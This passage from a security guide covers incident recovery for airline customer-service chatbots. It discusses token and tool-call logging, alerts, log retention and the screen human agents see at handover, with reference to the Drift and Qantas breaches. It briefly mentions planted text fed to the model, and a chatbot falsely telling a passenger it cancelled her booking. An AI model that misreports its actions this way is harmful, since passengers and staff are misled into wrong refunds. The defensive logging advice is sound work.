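An hour is enough to contain such an attack, but the investigation takes longer. Cloudflare notified affected customers ten days after it first heard of the breach. Before reconnecting outside services, it gave each one new secrets and tighter controls. An airline could similarly reopen its tools gradually, starting with seat changes and ending with refunds.

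### Logs and alerts that make recovery possible

The steps above depend on records that an airline must start collecting before a breach. Chat transcripts would have contained no trace of the Drift thefts, because the intruder never used the chat.

| Log | What it should contain | What staff can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Credential use | Token ID, passenger, network address, time | Whether someone used a token outside the chatbot |
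| Tool calls | Conversation ID, function, arguments, the gate's decision, result | What the chatbot attempted and what ran |
| Model input | IDs of the messages, bookings and documents the model read | Where planted text came from |
| Booking changes | Old value, new value, credential, time | What to restore |
| Reads and exports | Number of records, passengers affected, types of data | Whom to notify, and about what |

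Logging the token's ID is enough to trace it, and storing the token itself would give anyone who stole the logs a working credential. Card and passport numbers should also be left out of the logged arguments.

Some of these logs have to come from the systems that hold the data, because a supplier's own logs may be incomplete or under the intruder's control. Larsen and colleagues advise Drift's customers to check Salesforce's records of logins and queries, and Cloudflare warns that traffic between two outside services can be hard to log. Before connecting a chatbot, an airline should find out whether its customer-service platform records such traffic and whether that costs extra.

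According to Salesloft's summary of the final investigation, the intrusion began on 22 March, almost five months before Salesloft revoked the tokens. Logs deleted after 30 days would no longer have covered the start. An airline can keep tool-call logs for a year and still delete transcripts after 90 days, as long as the logs refer to messages by ID and don't copy their text.

Useful alerts would include a token used from an unknown address, a change without a matching conversation, a change of contact details followed by a refund request, and a new application connecting to the customer-service platform. Reading an unusually large number of records also needs an alert and a hard limit. With a limit of 100 records an hour, copying the 5.67 million Qantas records through one account would take about six and a half years.

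Somebody also has to receive the alerts. On the Saturday of the attack, Qantas's platform generated two alerts about an unusual number of failed logins, but staff noticed them only on Monday morning. Qantas froze the account that day, and the regulator considered its response prompt. A weekend is too long to wait when a chatbot can issue refunds, so for the clearest signs of misuse, such as a token used from an unknown address, the gateway should suspend the credential automatically and then call the engineer on duty.

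### What staff need to see at handover

With the write tools off, many more passengers will reach human agents, who need more than the model's summary to avoid repeating its mistakes. Their screen should show:

- the passenger's own words, separate from the summary, as plain text that can't run a script;
- whether the passenger signed in, and any further proof of identity;
- each tool call, with the result recorded by the reservation system;
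- each refused call and the rule that blocked it;
- any change to the booking during the suspicious period.

If the chatbot wrongly tells a passenger that it has cancelled her booking, an agent who reads only the summary may refund a ticket she can still use. The tool-call record would show that the booking is still active.

Agents should not treat knowledge of a complaint as proof of identity, because a thief may have the complaint file. They also need a way to check instructions that seem to come from colleagues. A caller claiming to be from IT would sound especially convincing during a real outage, so agents should hang up and call back on a number from the airline's directory before connecting any software or changing a setting.
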